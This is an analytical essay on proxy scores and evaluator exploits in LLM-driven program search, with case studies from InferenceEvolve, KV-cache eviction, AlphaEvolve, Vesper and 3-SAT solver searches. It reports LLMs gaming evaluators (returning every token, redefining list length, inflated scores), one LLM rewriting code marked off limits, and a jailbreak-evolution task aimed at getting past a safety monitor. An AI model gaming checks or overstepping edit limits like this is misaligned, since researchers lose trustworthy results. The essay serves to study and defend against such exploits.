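Program search raises the proxy score more than best-of-n does, because each round starts from the winners of earlier rounds. Suppose every new program changes its parent's proxy score and true quality by random amounts with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. Ten rounds of ten candidates, each starting from the last winner, raise the proxy score by about 15.4 and true quality by 7.7. A single batch of 100 candidates raises them by 2.5 and 1.25. Repeated selection therefore improves true quality much more with the same number of programs, but it also makes the gap between the proxy gain and the true gain about six times as large.

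Once a search has found a program close to the best that the data allow, few changes can make it more accurate, but many may still raise its proxy score. Selection then favours changes that exploit the proxy's errors, and true quality can fall. A search that starts from a sound program reaches this stage early. In the truth-guided ACIC 2016 run that Wang and colleagues describe, the error was 1.028 at an early checkpoint and still 1.028 at the end. If that run is typical, a proxy-guided search on ACIC 2016 spent most of its 100 iterations with little true improvement left to find.

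The proxy also influences what the LLM writes. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) separates a system's ability to propose novel candidates from its evaluator's accuracy in scoring them. In an evolutionary search the two are linked, because the score determines which programs appear in the next prompt. *Adaptive Proxy Evaluation for Autonomously Improving ML Agents* (Baskaran, Hebbar and colleagues) describes a related problem in systems that search for machine-learning models. These systems often save computation by judging a model after a short training run, and a weak proxy of this kind promotes models that look good early and fail later.

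### How a program can exploit people's own outcomes

InferenceEvolve's proxy has a weakness that could produce a true reversal. Candidate programs receive the same outcomes that the evaluator uses to build its pseudo-outcomes, so an estimate and its pseudo-outcome can share noise. The expected squared distance between them includes the term

$$-2\,\mathbb{E}[(\hat\tau_i-\tau_i)(\tilde\tau_i-\tau_i)],$$

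where the expectation is the covariance between the program's error and the noise in the pseudo-outcome. When this covariance is positive, the distance can fall even as the true error grows.

For the treated person with a true effect of 3 and a pseudo-outcome of 13, a program that returns 13 has a true squared error of 100. Its squared distance from the pseudo-outcome is zero, because the noise term adds 100 to that error and the covariance term subtracts 200.

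A program could do this approximately by fitting its own nuisance models and computing its own pseudo-outcomes. It doesn't have to return them directly. Many sound estimators compute pseudo-outcomes and then average them over similar people, which removes most of the noise. The trouble starts when a program averages over too few people. The table shows what happens in the example group, where everyone has the same covariates, if the program's pseudo-outcomes match the evaluator's:

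| People in each average | Distance to pseudo-outcomes | True √PEHE |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in a very large group | 5.00 | 0 |
| 25 | 4.90 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 4.47 | 2.24 |
| 1 | 0 | 5.00 |

The two squared errors always add up to 25, so any reduction in the proxy's squared error increases the estimates' squared error by the same amount. In a large sample, no program that uses only covariates can get below a distance of 5. A shorter distance can mean a better program down to 5, but a distance below 5 means the program is fitting noise. This is a change of regime in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense.

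The effect on the complete proxy score is large compared with the differences the score is meant to detect. With correct nuisance models, the correct program scores 0.718. Averaging over five people raises this to 0.724, and returning each person's own pseudo-outcome raises it to 0.910. A program with independent errors of 2, which the proxy should clearly penalise, scores 0.714.

The R-loss has a similar weakness. With correct nuisance models, each of its terms expands to

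$$(u_i-v_i\hat\tau_i)^2=\varepsilon_i^2-2\varepsilon_i v_i(\hat\tau_i-\tau_i)+v_i^2(\hat\tau_i-\tau_i)^2.$$

The middle term averages to zero only if the estimate does not depend on $\varepsilon_i$, the unexplained part of person $i$'s outcome. A program can bring the whole R-loss to zero by returning $u_i/v_i$ for everyone, which is 5.5 for the treated person with an outcome of 10 and −7 for an untreated person with an outcome of 7. In the example group, this program would have a √PEHE of 9.

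The published truth-guided program for LaLonde computes exactly this ratio and uses it legitimately, as the target for a ridge regression on eight covariates. The regression smooths away most of each person's own noise. A simple edit would make the program return the unsmoothed ratio instead. That edit would improve the R-loss, but a truth-guided score would penalise it heavily.

The seed program may also have fitted some of this noise. According to the published code excerpts, it fits a model to the imputed effects of untreated people, then uses it to estimate effects for everyone, including those same people. Each imputed effect contains the person's own outcome, and boosted trees can reproduce part of it. More flexible trees would reproduce more, lowering both the distance to the pseudo-outcomes and the R-loss. An LLM could therefore worsen the overfitting just by adjusting ordinary settings.

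Wang and colleagues do not report whether any of their programs exploited people's own outcomes, or whether they checked. This is easy to check using the evolved programs, which they say are in their public code repository. They also provide a web viewer that shows how the code changed between checkpoints. The simplest test is to change one person's outcome slightly, run the program again and see how much that person's estimated effect moves compared with everyone else's.

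### What went wrong on ACIC 2016?

Wang and colleagues do not explain why proxy guidance failed on ACIC 2016. A systematic error, which more data would not remove, is a more likely cause than random noise. Each full evaluation used 20 replicates of 4,802 people, or about 96,000 pseudo-outcomes, so noise should have mostly averaged out for any program that uses only covariates.

The programs may have exploited each unit's own outcome, which would explain why √PEHE was double that of the truth-guided runs. But this would add noise to individual estimates while leaving their average close to the evaluator's target. On ACIC 2016, the error in the average effect was also 49% higher than under truth guidance, so something else must have contributed. Exploiting own outcomes better explains the two bad runs on IHDP, where individual estimates were poor but estimates of the average effect were good.

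Poor nuisance models could explain the error in the average effect. The proxy scores a program's average against the mean of the pseudo-outcomes, so a successful search would copy any error in that mean. The proxy-guided runs had similar ATE errors, averaging 0.170 with a best of 0.156, as expected if they had all moved towards a target with an error of about that size. The evaluator used a fixed set of models, and Wang and colleagues mention no tuning for each benchmark. Mahajan and colleagues, working with a fixed list of estimators, credited tuning for much of their best proxy's success.

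The individual errors are harder to explain by inaccurate nuisance models alone. Suppose the pseudo-outcomes are off by $b(x)$ on average for people with covariates $x$. Among programs that use only covariates, the one that best fits the proxy then returns $\tau(x)+b(x)$, so its true error is the root mean square of $b$. This would have to be about 2 to produce the observed √PEHE of 2.04. An off-the-shelf causal forest had a total error of only 1.28 on the same benchmark, so the evaluator's nuisance models would have to be very inaccurate to leave an error of 2 after the doubly robust correction.

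The R-loss may have contributed more than its weight of 0.2 suggests. In the example group, errors of 2 in a program's estimates increase the loss by 0.0092, and 0.0052 of this comes from the R-loss, because $\phi$ flattens the much larger distance to the pseudo-outcomes. The evaluator also predicts $\hat m$ for the R-loss with ridge regression alone, which cannot capture curved relationships. If the propensity model is wrong too, the R-loss can favour the wrong effects. Selecting from the fixed list by R-loss also worked poorly on ACIC 2016. But the R-loss was also part of the proxy on IHDP and LaLonde, where the average cost was much smaller.

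ACIC 2016 also has the most covariates, with 58, a mix of numerical and categorical. IHDP has 25 and LaLonde has eight. The harm from proxy guidance follows the same order, but this is weak evidence because there are only three benchmarks and they differ in many other ways. The truth-guided programs performed well with the same 58 covariates, so the number of covariates alone doesn't explain the failure. It could matter indirectly, by making the evaluator's nuisance models less accurate or by giving flexible programs more ways to single out individuals and fit their noise.

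The prompt probably did not cause the gap to widen. It contained an instruction to "minimise" a score that the search was maximising, but the published prompt for IHDP has the same mistake, and runs guided by the true objective did well on both benchmarks.

The most plausible explanation is that inaccurate nuisance models shifted the average effects and that programs also fitted individual noise. The evidence for fitting noise is still indirect. The proxy-guided programs for ACIC 2016 were among those that lengthened most, which is consistent with a search that kept finding small gains in the proxy, but code can grow longer for many other reasons.

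### Why might a proxy have helped on ACIC 2022?

The lower error of proxy-guided runs on ACIC 2022 may be due to chance, since the difference was about as large as its standard error. But there are reasons a proxy could do well there.

The main difference between the two benchmarks is what a program returns when it matches the proxy's target perfectly. On ACIC 2016 it returns a very noisy number for each person, while on ACIC 2022 it returns one doubly robust difference-in-differences estimate for each replicate. Even a search that fully optimised this part of the proxy on ACIC 2022 would therefore end with a sound estimator, with the same error as that method.

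The target may also have provided information that the LLM lacked. The truth-guided run in the supplement took 22 iterations to start subtracting each practice's earlier spending. The proxy's target already compares spending before and after the programme, so a candidate gets closer to the target by making the same comparison. The target also uses a propensity model, which could have steered the search towards correcting for confounding even though the prompt wrongly described the data as a randomised trial.

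A search can also overfit the truth-guided score. Gao and colleagues describe overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the score on a finite sample is a proxy for performance on new data. On ACIC 2022, the truth-guided search scored each program on 30 replicates, with one true effect in each. If the errors are roughly normal, an RMSE of 20 on 30 replicates has a standard error of about 2.6, so a search through 100 programs could easily choose one that did well on those replicates by chance.

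A proxy can be less vulnerable to this kind of luck. The program's estimate and the proxy's target come from the same data, so a random rise in spending among treated practices raises both and partly cancels when the evaluator compares them. This hides a real error but may also make it easier to tell which of two programs uses the better method. The proxy-guided runs did vary less than the truth-guided ones.

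*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that reinforcement learning can stall around a bad output if the proxy gives it a mediocre score, even one too low for that output to win in the end. By the same reasoning, an inaccurate proxy could also help a program search by underrating a mediocre program that the search might otherwise stall around. InferenceEvolve's archive keeps many programs at once, so it may be less prone to stalling than the training methods in that paper.

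## What happens when the evaluator itself has a fault?

A rising score can be misleading because of drift or an evaluator exploit. In drift, the evaluator computes its score as intended, but the score measures the wrong thing. In an evaluator exploit, the program breaks an assumption that the evaluator relies on but never checks. For example, a search that rewards programs for predicting earnings accurately may drift away from programs that accurately estimate how training affects earnings. If the evaluator also averages the error only over people for whom the program returns a prediction, a program can exploit this by skipping difficult cases. Adding a missing check is usually easy, but correcting drift requires a different score.

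### A compressed cache that kept everything

When an LLM reads a prompt, it stores numbers called keys and values for every token (a word or part of a word). For long prompts, this KV cache can take up more memory than the model itself. An eviction policy saves memory by discarding the tokens that seem least important. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve to search for better policies. Each candidate program had one function that scored the tokens and another that returned the positions of those to keep. The evaluator discarded the rest and measured the LLM's accuracy on RULER, a set of long-prompt tasks.

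Two of four runs produced programs that scored 95.6 at a setting that should have discarded 88% of the cache. The LLM scored 95.7 with its full cache, so these results were suspiciously good. The researchers inspected the tokens and found that both programs had kept all of them.

The cause was a small edit to a function that reordered all the positions so that the $k$ best came last, then returned only the last $k$. The LLM had deleted the second step, so the function returned every position. The evaluator never compared the length of that list with the number of tokens allowed, so the accuracy it measured was correct but came from an uncompressed cache.

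When Poudel and colleagues restored the missing step in both programs and retested them, the scores fell to 68.2 and 27.0. The best existing method scored 70.6, and a policy from one of their more successful searches scored 84.6. The exploit had hidden that one program was close to existing methods and the other was worse than all five existing methods they tested. When a program keeps every token, its token scores don't affect the result, so the search can't select for good scoring functions.

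The same fault appeared in a longer search of 1,500 iterations. This time the function that chose the positions was outside the code marked as editable by the LLM. At iteration 1073, the best program scored 90.7 at a setting that discards 83% of the cache, close to the 91.2 of the researchers' best policy. At iteration 1264, a program that scored 95.6 replaced it. The LLM had rewritten the function, even though it was off limits, and dropped the same step.

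The markers were only comments in the code. Poudel and colleagues found that OpenEvolve's default prompt did not mention them and the software did not reject edits outside them. Earlier in the same run, another edit had cut a locked data structure from 22 fields to five. The researchers reported the program from iteration 1073 as the run's result, but anyone who took the final winner would have got a policy that saves no memory.

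### Loopholes in mathematical searches

An evaluator can often check a mathematical construction exactly, but some conditions apply at infinitely many points, and a program can check only some of those points. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve exploited evaluators that replaced a condition such as positivity everywhere with a check at separate points.

Suppose an evaluator tests whether a function is positive at $x=0, 0.01, 0.02, \ldots$ The function $\cos(200\pi x)$ equals 1 at all these points, so it passes, but it falls to −1 halfway between them. A finer grid would catch this function, but a faster wave could still pass. A safer check also limits how steep the function can be. If the absolute value of its slope never exceeds $L$ and the points are $h$ apart, the function can fall at most $Lh/2$ below the lower of two neighbouring values. So if the function is greater than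 $Lh/2$ at every grid point, it is also positive between them.

Georgiev and colleagues also saw the search exploit unreliable answers from cheap LLMs used in some set-ups. In other cases, the search favoured stable but trivial solutions that the researchers did not want. This is closer to drift, since a trivial solution may satisfy every condition in the evaluator.

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner et al., 2026) studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. Exploits were a frequent problem. One participant described a program that defined its own type of list and changed what "length" meant for it. The program did not have to edit the evaluator, which AlphaEvolve does not allow. If an evaluator relies on an object's own definition of length, a candidate program that defines the object controls the result. A cap set evaluator with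 this weakness could count a thousand points in a list of ten. Copying the output into an ordinary list of plain numbers before scoring it would prevent this.

One mathematician said of the search that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating." The mathematicians mostly tightened their evaluators by trial and error. They ran a short experiment, looked at the constructions it produced, closed any loophole they found and started again. Some added penalties or a second measure, such as the best score among solutions with no violations.

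### Crashed servers and lucky probes at Google DeepMind

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used AlphaEvolve to improve the instructions for writing jailbreaks, prompts that get an LLM to help with a harmful request. In early runs, the evaluator counted a missing response as a success, so some candidates scored well by producing jailbreaks so long that they crashed the servers.

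The researchers changed the rule so that a missing response counted as a failure. In the final version, a jailbreak succeeded only if it got past the monitor and another model judged the response harmful. AlphaEvolve then raised the success rate from 20% to 26%.

The other task was to design probes, small models that read Gemini's internal activity and flag requests for help with cyberattacks. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs, starting from an attention probe, which gives some tokens more weight than others. The search's progress chart showed large gains, but the improvement on test data was smaller.

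Kramár and colleagues blame part of this on noise. A probe's training starts from random numbers, and some starting points give better scores. They believe a large early improvement in the search came partly from keeping lucky results. The score was also very sensitive to small changes. It was the largest of several weighted error rates, with a weight of 200 on false alarms for ordinary requests and 4 on missed attacks. One extra false alarm per thousand ordinary requests therefore counted as much as missing another 5% of attacks.

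The researchers trained each design from several random starting points to reduce the noise. If the results are independent, averaging four of them halves the noise. Averaging doesn't fix an evaluator exploit, because a program that crashes the server can do so on every run.

The test results also show drift. The table compares the original attention probe with the final evolved one:

| Test measure (lower is better) | Original probe | Evolved probe |
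|---|---|---|
| Missed attacks in long prompts | 87.88% | 4.76% |
| False alarms on long harmless prompts | 0.0% | 1.72% |
| Missed attacks using known jailbreaks | 2.40% | 11.28% |
| Missed attacks using newly generated jailbreaks | 43.39% | 27.61% |
| Overall weighted error | 3.53% | 2.53% |
| Overall weighted error with less weight on missed attacks | 0.94% | 0.96% |

The search score did not include jailbreaks, and the evolved probe missed more than four times as many known jailbreaks. It did better on newly generated ones, so leaving a type of input out of the score does not always make the probe worse at detecting it.

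Kramár and colleagues say the search closed about half the gap in test error between the original probe and a perfect one, but the overall error in the table fell by only 28%. The two figures use different weights, and the researchers retrained the evolved probe on more data before the final test, so noise can't explain all of the difference. When they gave missed attacks a fifth of the weight and chose new alarm thresholds, the improvement disappeared. The size of the improvement therefore depends heavily on how the user weighs one kind of error against another.

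### How one inflated score spreads

An exploit does more damage in an evolutionary search than in a one-off comparison, because high-scoring programs become parents. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes this problem in Vesper, a system that uses coding agents to write and test candidate programs. The task was to place 26 non-overlapping circles in a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii was as large as possible. Valid solutions reached about 2.636. In runs that used GPT-5.2-Codex without checking for exploits, the highest recorded scores were above 10 billion.

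Vesper's settings show how quickly such a program could take over:

1. Vesper keeps five islands with at most five programs on each. It chooses a parent from the top 20% by score with a probability of 0.7. On a full island, the top 20% is a single program, so one exploit can become the parent of about 70% of new candidates there.
2. Many of its descendants are likely to inherit the faulty code and the inflated score. They can then push honest programs out of the small population.
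3. After every 50 candidates, Vesper copies top programs to neighbouring islands. The islands form a ring, so an exploit could reach all five within 200 candidates.

Valid improvements can't reverse this, because a better packing might raise the sum of the radii by 0.001, which is negligible against a score of 10 billion. A MAP-Elites archive, which Vesper does not use, would slow the exploit's spread but not stop it, because the exploit's descendants can land in other cells.

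Even without detection, however, the best valid packing by GPT-5.2-Codex scored 2.63599, as good as the best result with detection, so the experiment does not show that exploits ruined the search. The model matched the human record after using about a tenth of its budget, so it may have found good packings before exploits spread. Drawing 30% of parents from lower-scoring programs may also have helped the search keep improving programs that did not use exploits. Exploits probably do more damage on tasks where progress is slow.

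### Checking the output

The most direct defence is to reject invalid output before scoring it. After the KV cache exploit, Poudel and colleagues made the evaluator check at every stage that a program returned exactly the allowed number of positions, with no duplicates and none outside the prompt. The evaluator treats a violation as invalid output instead of applying a score penalty, which might be too small to cancel out the benefit of cheating.

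The length check is looser for policies that keep whole chunks of tokens, because their output may not match the allowed number exactly. The researchers propose an extra check for programs that keep everything. They also propose rejecting edits outside the markers and stating this rule in the LLM's prompt.

An evaluator can also reject impossible scores. In the circle task, the circles' total area can't exceed the square's area of 1, so $\pi\sum r_i^2\le 1$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

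$$\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{26} r_i\Bigr)^2\le 26\sum_{i=1}^{26} r_i^2\le\frac{26}{\pi},$$

so the sum of the radii is at most 2.88. This one line would catch a score of 10 billion, though not a false score of 2.7. In the KV cache case, a score close to that of the full cache was a similar warning sign, but not proof of a fault.

Another approach is to give the candidate no control over the data and settings that define the test. *Progress over Points* (2025) describes a search for faster ways to train a language model. The LLM can edit any part of the training program, but the evaluator runs the code with its own training and validation data, sequence length and loss function. A candidate can still redefine the loss in its code, but this has no effect on its score.

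Output checks still let some exploits through. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) examined LLM-written kernels, small programs that run calculations on graphics processors. The benchmark first corrected an unfair speed comparison and added hidden correctness tests. Two LLM judges then inspected the 453 kernels that passed and still appeared faster than the standard version. The audit confirmed six exploits (1.3%), but the judges may have missed others.

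### Criticising the evaluator before the run

AlphaEvolve's interface for mathematicians includes a critique agent, an LLM that reads the experiment's set-up before the search starts. Its prompt lists faults that the AlphaEvolve team had already seen. Users can also run the starting program and evaluator in a test that uses little compute, then look at the scores and pictures it produces. This catches some mistakes before a search that may take days and thousands of LLM calls.

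Bäuerle and colleagues report that the agent found common faults effectively and that users found it helpful. They do not measure how many faults it caught or missed, and they acknowledge limited evidence that their tools work. Exploits remained common during the searches. A checklist of known faults is unlikely to include something as unusual as changing how a list's length is defined.

### Inspecting candidates with a second agent

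Vesper looks for exploits during the search. After a candidate gets its score, a second agent reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Vesper does not use flagged programs as parents. In these experiments, the second agent was GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, a cheaper model than the one that wrote most of the exploits.

The inspector flagged 7.8% of GPT-5.2-Codex's candidates in one set-up and 16.6% in another, where the agents could also consult a database of earlier attempts. It flagged none of GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini's candidates. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models produce more exploits. The inspector might have been worse at recognising exploits by GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, the model it runs on, but that model's highest scores were also normal in runs without detection, which supports their conclusion. The evidence comes from only two models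 on a single task.

Nobody checked the flags against a reliable answer, so these percentages are not error rates. The scores do provide a partial test of the inspector. With it switched on, the highest score left in any run was a valid 2.63599, so it caught every program with an impossibly high score. This is impressive, because one miss is enough to corrupt the search. If a run produces 26 exploits and the inspector has a 95% chance of catching each, at least one gets through about 74% of the time. The scores don't show how many legitimate programs the inspector wrongly rejected.

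Inspection also uses up budget and may not raise scores. Ishibashi and colleagues say that it improved GPT-5.2-Codex's results, but the published best scores do not show this. Without the database, the best score was the same with and without inspection. With the database, it was lower with inspection (2.63110) than without (2.63599). GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini also did worse with inspection, which used part of the budget without finding anything. There were only two runs per set-up, so these differences could be due to chance. The clearest benefit of inspection is that the top-ranked program is valid.

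Studies outside program search have found mixed results on how well LLMs detect exploits. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of cheating by coding agents, found LLM judges highly effective. Human reviewers checked every problem that a judge or automated test had flagged, so the false alarm rates are reliable. They assumed that the remaining solutions were honest, so the number of missed exploits is unknown.

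*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty evaluators, reports weaker results for an LLM detector on artificial examples of cheating. Its macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms, was 0.45. Letting the detector compare ten attempts at once raised the score to 0.63. For semantic exploits, where the cheating lies in what the code does and not in an obvious trick, scores ranged from 0 to 0.4.

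Even judging ordinary correctness is hard for these models. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025) reports that LLM verifiers were right 82% of the time about whether a kernel would compile, 80% about memory errors and 73% about numerical errors, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers tuned each verifier on only 30 kernels, so these figures are rough. An inspector with similar accuracy would be a poor filter on its own. If 8% of candidates were exploits and the inspector judged 80% of both exploits and honest programs correctly, about three-quarters of its flags would be false alarms.

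### Why drift is harder to see

Many exploits are visible in the code. Anyone who knows that an eviction policy must discard tokens can see that the KV cache program doesn't, and a one-line test confirms it. The score may also be impossible, or suspiciously close to a known limit. Restoring the missing step makes the inflated score disappear, which confirms that the exploit produced it.

Drift usually leaves no such evidence. The evolved Gemini probe's design breaks no rule, and Kramár and colleagues found that it missed more known jailbreaks only by testing it on them. In the ACIC 2016 experiments, a proxy-guided program could return a valid estimate for every person and still be worse than an off-the-shelf method. An inspector that checks whether the code attempts the task would have no reason to flag such a program. The code can also get harder to read as a search goes on. Late in the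 probe search, the best programs contained comments about ideas such as "Holographic Attention", probably because one of the prompts included a request for crazy ideas.

Some exploits are hard to spot. A function that is positive only at the test points may look ordinary, and a causal estimator that fits each person's own outcome may differ from a sound one only in how flexible its trees are.

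## Does combining several proxies protect the search?

Using several proxies at once may protect the search from drift, because a program that scores well through one proxy's errors may score badly on another. This helps only if the proxies have different errors. In *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026) tried this approach on a problem where the true objective can be measured, but only with a lot of resources.

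### Judging solvers by small puzzles

3-SAT is a standard logic puzzle with variables that can each be true or false, and a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". A solver has to find values that satisfy every condition. The puzzles in this study had 4.3 conditions per variable, and the researchers generated each puzzle around a hidden solution.

The candidate programs, which Zhang and colleagues call designs, contain equations that move the variables towards a solution in small steps. The goal was to solve large puzzles in few steps. But a design that is fast with 100 variables may slow down drastically beyond 1,000, and testing every design on large puzzles would take too much computation. The evaluator therefore started with small puzzles and made them about 41% larger each time. Only designs that ranked well went on to puzzles with more than 640 variables,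 and only the best went beyond 1,280, up to a maximum of 2,560. A design's reach is the largest size at which it solved more than half of 100 puzzles within a step limit.

A proxy in this search is a function that turns these partial results into a single score. A human expert wrote the first one, and an LLM wrote 41 more as the search went on.

### A vote weighted by agreement

The search combined the proxies into a consensus ranking as follows:

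1. Score every design with every proxy, and turn each proxy's scores into a ranking.
2. Compare each pair of proxies using Kendall's τ. This is the share of pairs of designs that both proxies put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.
3. Give each proxy a weight equal to its median τ with the others, or zero if the median is negative.
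4. Multiply that weight by 0.9 for each round since the proxy was new, so that recent proxies count for more.
5. Average each design's ranks using these weights.

Here is a small example with four designs and four proxies of the same age:

| Proxy | Ranking, best first | Median τ | Share of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | 0.67 | 50% |
| 2 | A, B, D, C | 0.33 | 25% |
| 3 | B, A, C, D | 0.33 | 25% |
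| 4 | D, C, B, A | −0.67 | 0% |

The consensus order is A, B, C, D, and the fourth proxy has no influence on it. That helps if the fourth proxy is misleading, but it would also have no influence if it were the only accurate one.

A supervising agent, also an LLM, periodically reviewed the proxies against the research goal and could multiply their weights up or down.

### Consensus against a single fixed proxy

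Zhang and colleagues then ran new searches with different scoring methods, all starting from a solver with a reach of 453.

| Scoring method | Reach after 56 new designs | Final reach | New designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full consensus | 905 | 1,280 | 166 |
| Consensus without the supervising agent | 905 | 905 | 166 |
| Expert's proxy, first run | 1,280 | 2,560 | 166 |
| Expert's proxy, second run | 640 | 640 | 166 |
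| One LLM-written proxy | 905 | 905 | 62 |
| Share of puzzles solved at 320 variables | 453 | 453 | 62 |
| Average-log proxy, two runs | 453 | 453 | 62 and 57 |

Two of the fixed proxies produced no progress. One gives a score that stops improving once a design solves the puzzles with 320 variables, and the other can reward designs with a low reach. But the researchers picked these two because earlier results had shown their faults, so their results don't show how an ordinary fixed proxy would do. The LLM-written proxy was also fixed, and it did as well as the full consensus over the first 56 designs.

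Two runs with the expert's proxy and the same set-up finished four puzzle sizes apart, one with the best result and the other with one of the worst. The consensus runs with and without the supervising agent, one of each, finished only one size apart, so chance could easily explain the difference. An earlier, larger consensus campaign reached 1,810, but it isn't comparable because it pooled 414 designs from several searches. The consensus also drew on the expert's proxy, which was included in the vote and visible to the agents writing new proxies.

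The fastest solver came from the successful run with the expert's proxy. On fresh puzzles with 1,810 variables, it needed a median of 68,000 steps, while the two designs that led the consensus rankings in the earlier campaign needed 113,000 and 125,000. The original solver needed 3.1 million even after tuning. At 2,560 variables, the relative gap between the expert-guided and consensus designs narrowed to 497,000 steps against about 655,000, with overlapping confidence intervals. At 3,620 variables, no design solved half the puzzles, but one of the consensus designs, number 340, solved 27.4% and the expert-guided one 22.3%. The consensus rankings may therefore have led to a design that performs slightly better at very large sizes.

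### The case of design 247

The best evidence for the consensus is how it ranked design 247. The expert's proxy fits a power law and an exponential to a design's step counts, then predicts the number of steps at 2,000 variables from a blend of the two, giving more weight to the curve that fits better. Design 247 had results only up to 320 variables, and they followed a power law almost perfectly, so the blend gave almost no weight to the much worse exponential forecast. The expert's proxy ranked it second and ranked design 340, which had solved puzzles with 1,810 variables, sixth.

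Design 247 ranked 172nd in the consensus. The two rankings were nearly the same over the whole archive (rank correlation 0.961), but they differed sharply on a design near the top, where a search picks most of its parents.

The improvement may have come from writing better proxies rather than from combining them by vote. Many of the later proxies put most of their weight on the largest size a design had solved, and one such proxy on its own would probably have lowered design 247's score too.

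### Errors that survive averaging

Suppose $k$ proxies estimate the same quality, their errors have the same variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the average error is the sum of $k$ variances and $k(k-1)$ covariances, divided by $k^2$:

$$\frac{k\sigma^2+k(k-1)\rho\sigma^2}{k^2}=\sigma^2\Bigl(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}\Bigr).$$

The table shows how much of a single proxy's error variance is left:

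| Number of proxies | $\rho=0$ | $\rho=0.5$ | $\rho=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 67% | 87% |
| 10 | 10% | 55% | 82% |
| 42 | 2% | 51% | 80% |

Combining three proxies whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 leaves 87% of a single proxy's error variance and reduces the typical error by only 7%. At that correlation, adding more proxies can never bring the variance below 80%.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) bounds how much the proxies' average score overstates the winner's quality when a search keeps the top scorer. If very large errors are rare enough, the overstatement is at most a fixed offset plus $\sqrt{2v\log K}$, where $v$ bounds the spread of the average error and $K$ is the number of candidates. A search that tries 100 candidates with one proxy has the same bound as one that uses three proxies and tries about 200 candidates if the proxies'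 errors have a correlation of 0.8, or a million if the errors are independent. The bound covers a search that reacts to earlier scores only if the errors meet the same conditions after every round, and a search that keeps building on its winners may well violate them.

The correlation in the formula is between the proxies' errors, not their scores. Proxies' scores can agree because the proxies are accurate or because they share the same errors, and Afrin and Shihab prove that scores alone can't distinguish these cases. If every proxy overrates long programs by the same amount, the scores are the same as if long programs were that much better. Only an outside measure of quality can reveal the error. Weighting proxies by how closely they agree therefore favours shared errors as much as accuracy.

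In the 3-SAT study, voting among proxies worked in some cases and failed in others. It worked well when a single proxy's ranking disagreed with most of the others. Proxy 32's ranking did, and it automatically got no weight. Proxy 17 set a stricter standard for solving a size than the evaluator did, which could favour designs that did well on many small sizes over those that reached larger ones. Its ranking also disagreed with most of the others, and the supervising agent removed its vote.

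Mistakes that many proxies share are harder to catch. In one family of ten, the basic formula added a penalty for restarting after a failure, $\frac{u}{1-u}B$, where $u$ is the share of puzzles left unsolved and $B$ is the step limit. But the evaluator stopped each test as soon as a design had solved more than half the puzzles, so successful designs usually had a $u$ of about 0.49 however reliable they were, which made the penalty 96% of the step limit. By its last review, the supervising agent had removed all ten proxies from the vote. However, a block of 23 closely agreeing proxies held 74% of the total weight, and the agent's changes raised that to 90%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the vote can't distinguish an informative majority from an echo chamber. The same LLM, GPT-5.2, wrote every proxy except the first.

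All 42 proxies also relied on puzzles built around a hidden solution. On solvable puzzles generated without one, at 4.25 conditions per variable, design 340 had the same reach as the tuned original solver but needed 124,000 steps, compared with 71,000 for the original. It was still faster than the original on an easier set. No vote among the proxies could have exposed this weakness, because none of them had data on puzzles generated without a hidden solution.

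Research on reward models for LLMs had already found the same limit. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that combining several reward models made their errors harder to exploit, but some exploits worked on every model. Combining separately pretrained models helped more than combining models that differed only in the final stage of training. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove that averaging enough reward models with unbiased errors brings the result close to what the true reward would give, but that exploitation persists when the models share errors.

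### Three terms with the same ingredients

InferenceEvolve's proxy for individual effects also combines three terms, but they share inputs. The individual-fit and average-effect terms use the same pseudo-outcomes, and the R-loss uses the same propensity model and observed outcomes. An error in the propensity model can therefore affect all three terms. A program that returns each person's own pseudo-outcome brings both the individual-fit and average-effect terms to zero, so the average-effect term doesn't protect against that exploit.

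The evaluator also averages pseudo-outcomes from two kinds of outcome model, which has a similar weakness. The treated person in the earlier example, with an outcome of 10 and a true effect of 3, had a pseudo-outcome of 13. With the same propensity of 0.2, a second outcome model that predicts 7.5 with treatment and 5 without it gives $2.5+2.5/0.2=15$. The average, 14, is still far from 3 because both calculations use the same unusually high outcome and divide by the same propensity.

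Wang and colleagues don't report how strongly the errors in their three terms are correlated, and the terms measure somewhat different things, so the 87% in the table is only a rough guide. A more varied set of proxies might use different kinds of nuisance model, each fitted to different people, or include a score based on matching. But these proxies would still share any error from an unrecorded confounder such as motivation.

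### Using real results to correct the proxies

Several other systems change their proxies during the search, and the most convincing results come from checking the proxies against real measurements. In *Janus*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) first ran a search with a fixed proxy trained on variants of a fluorescent protein. The proxy's scores rose to about 5.6 as the measured fluorescence of the selected proteins fell to about 2.9.

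In this system, an LLM writes and keeps revising the proxies. A weighted group of proxies determines which candidates get a resource-intensive real evaluation, and only programs that pass that evaluation can become parents. A proxy's error can therefore waste an evaluation or leave a good candidate unevaluated, but it does not put a bad program into the population. Each proxy's weight depends on how well it has ranked programs with known results and on what happened to the candidates it recommended, so agreeing with the other proxies does not raise its weight.

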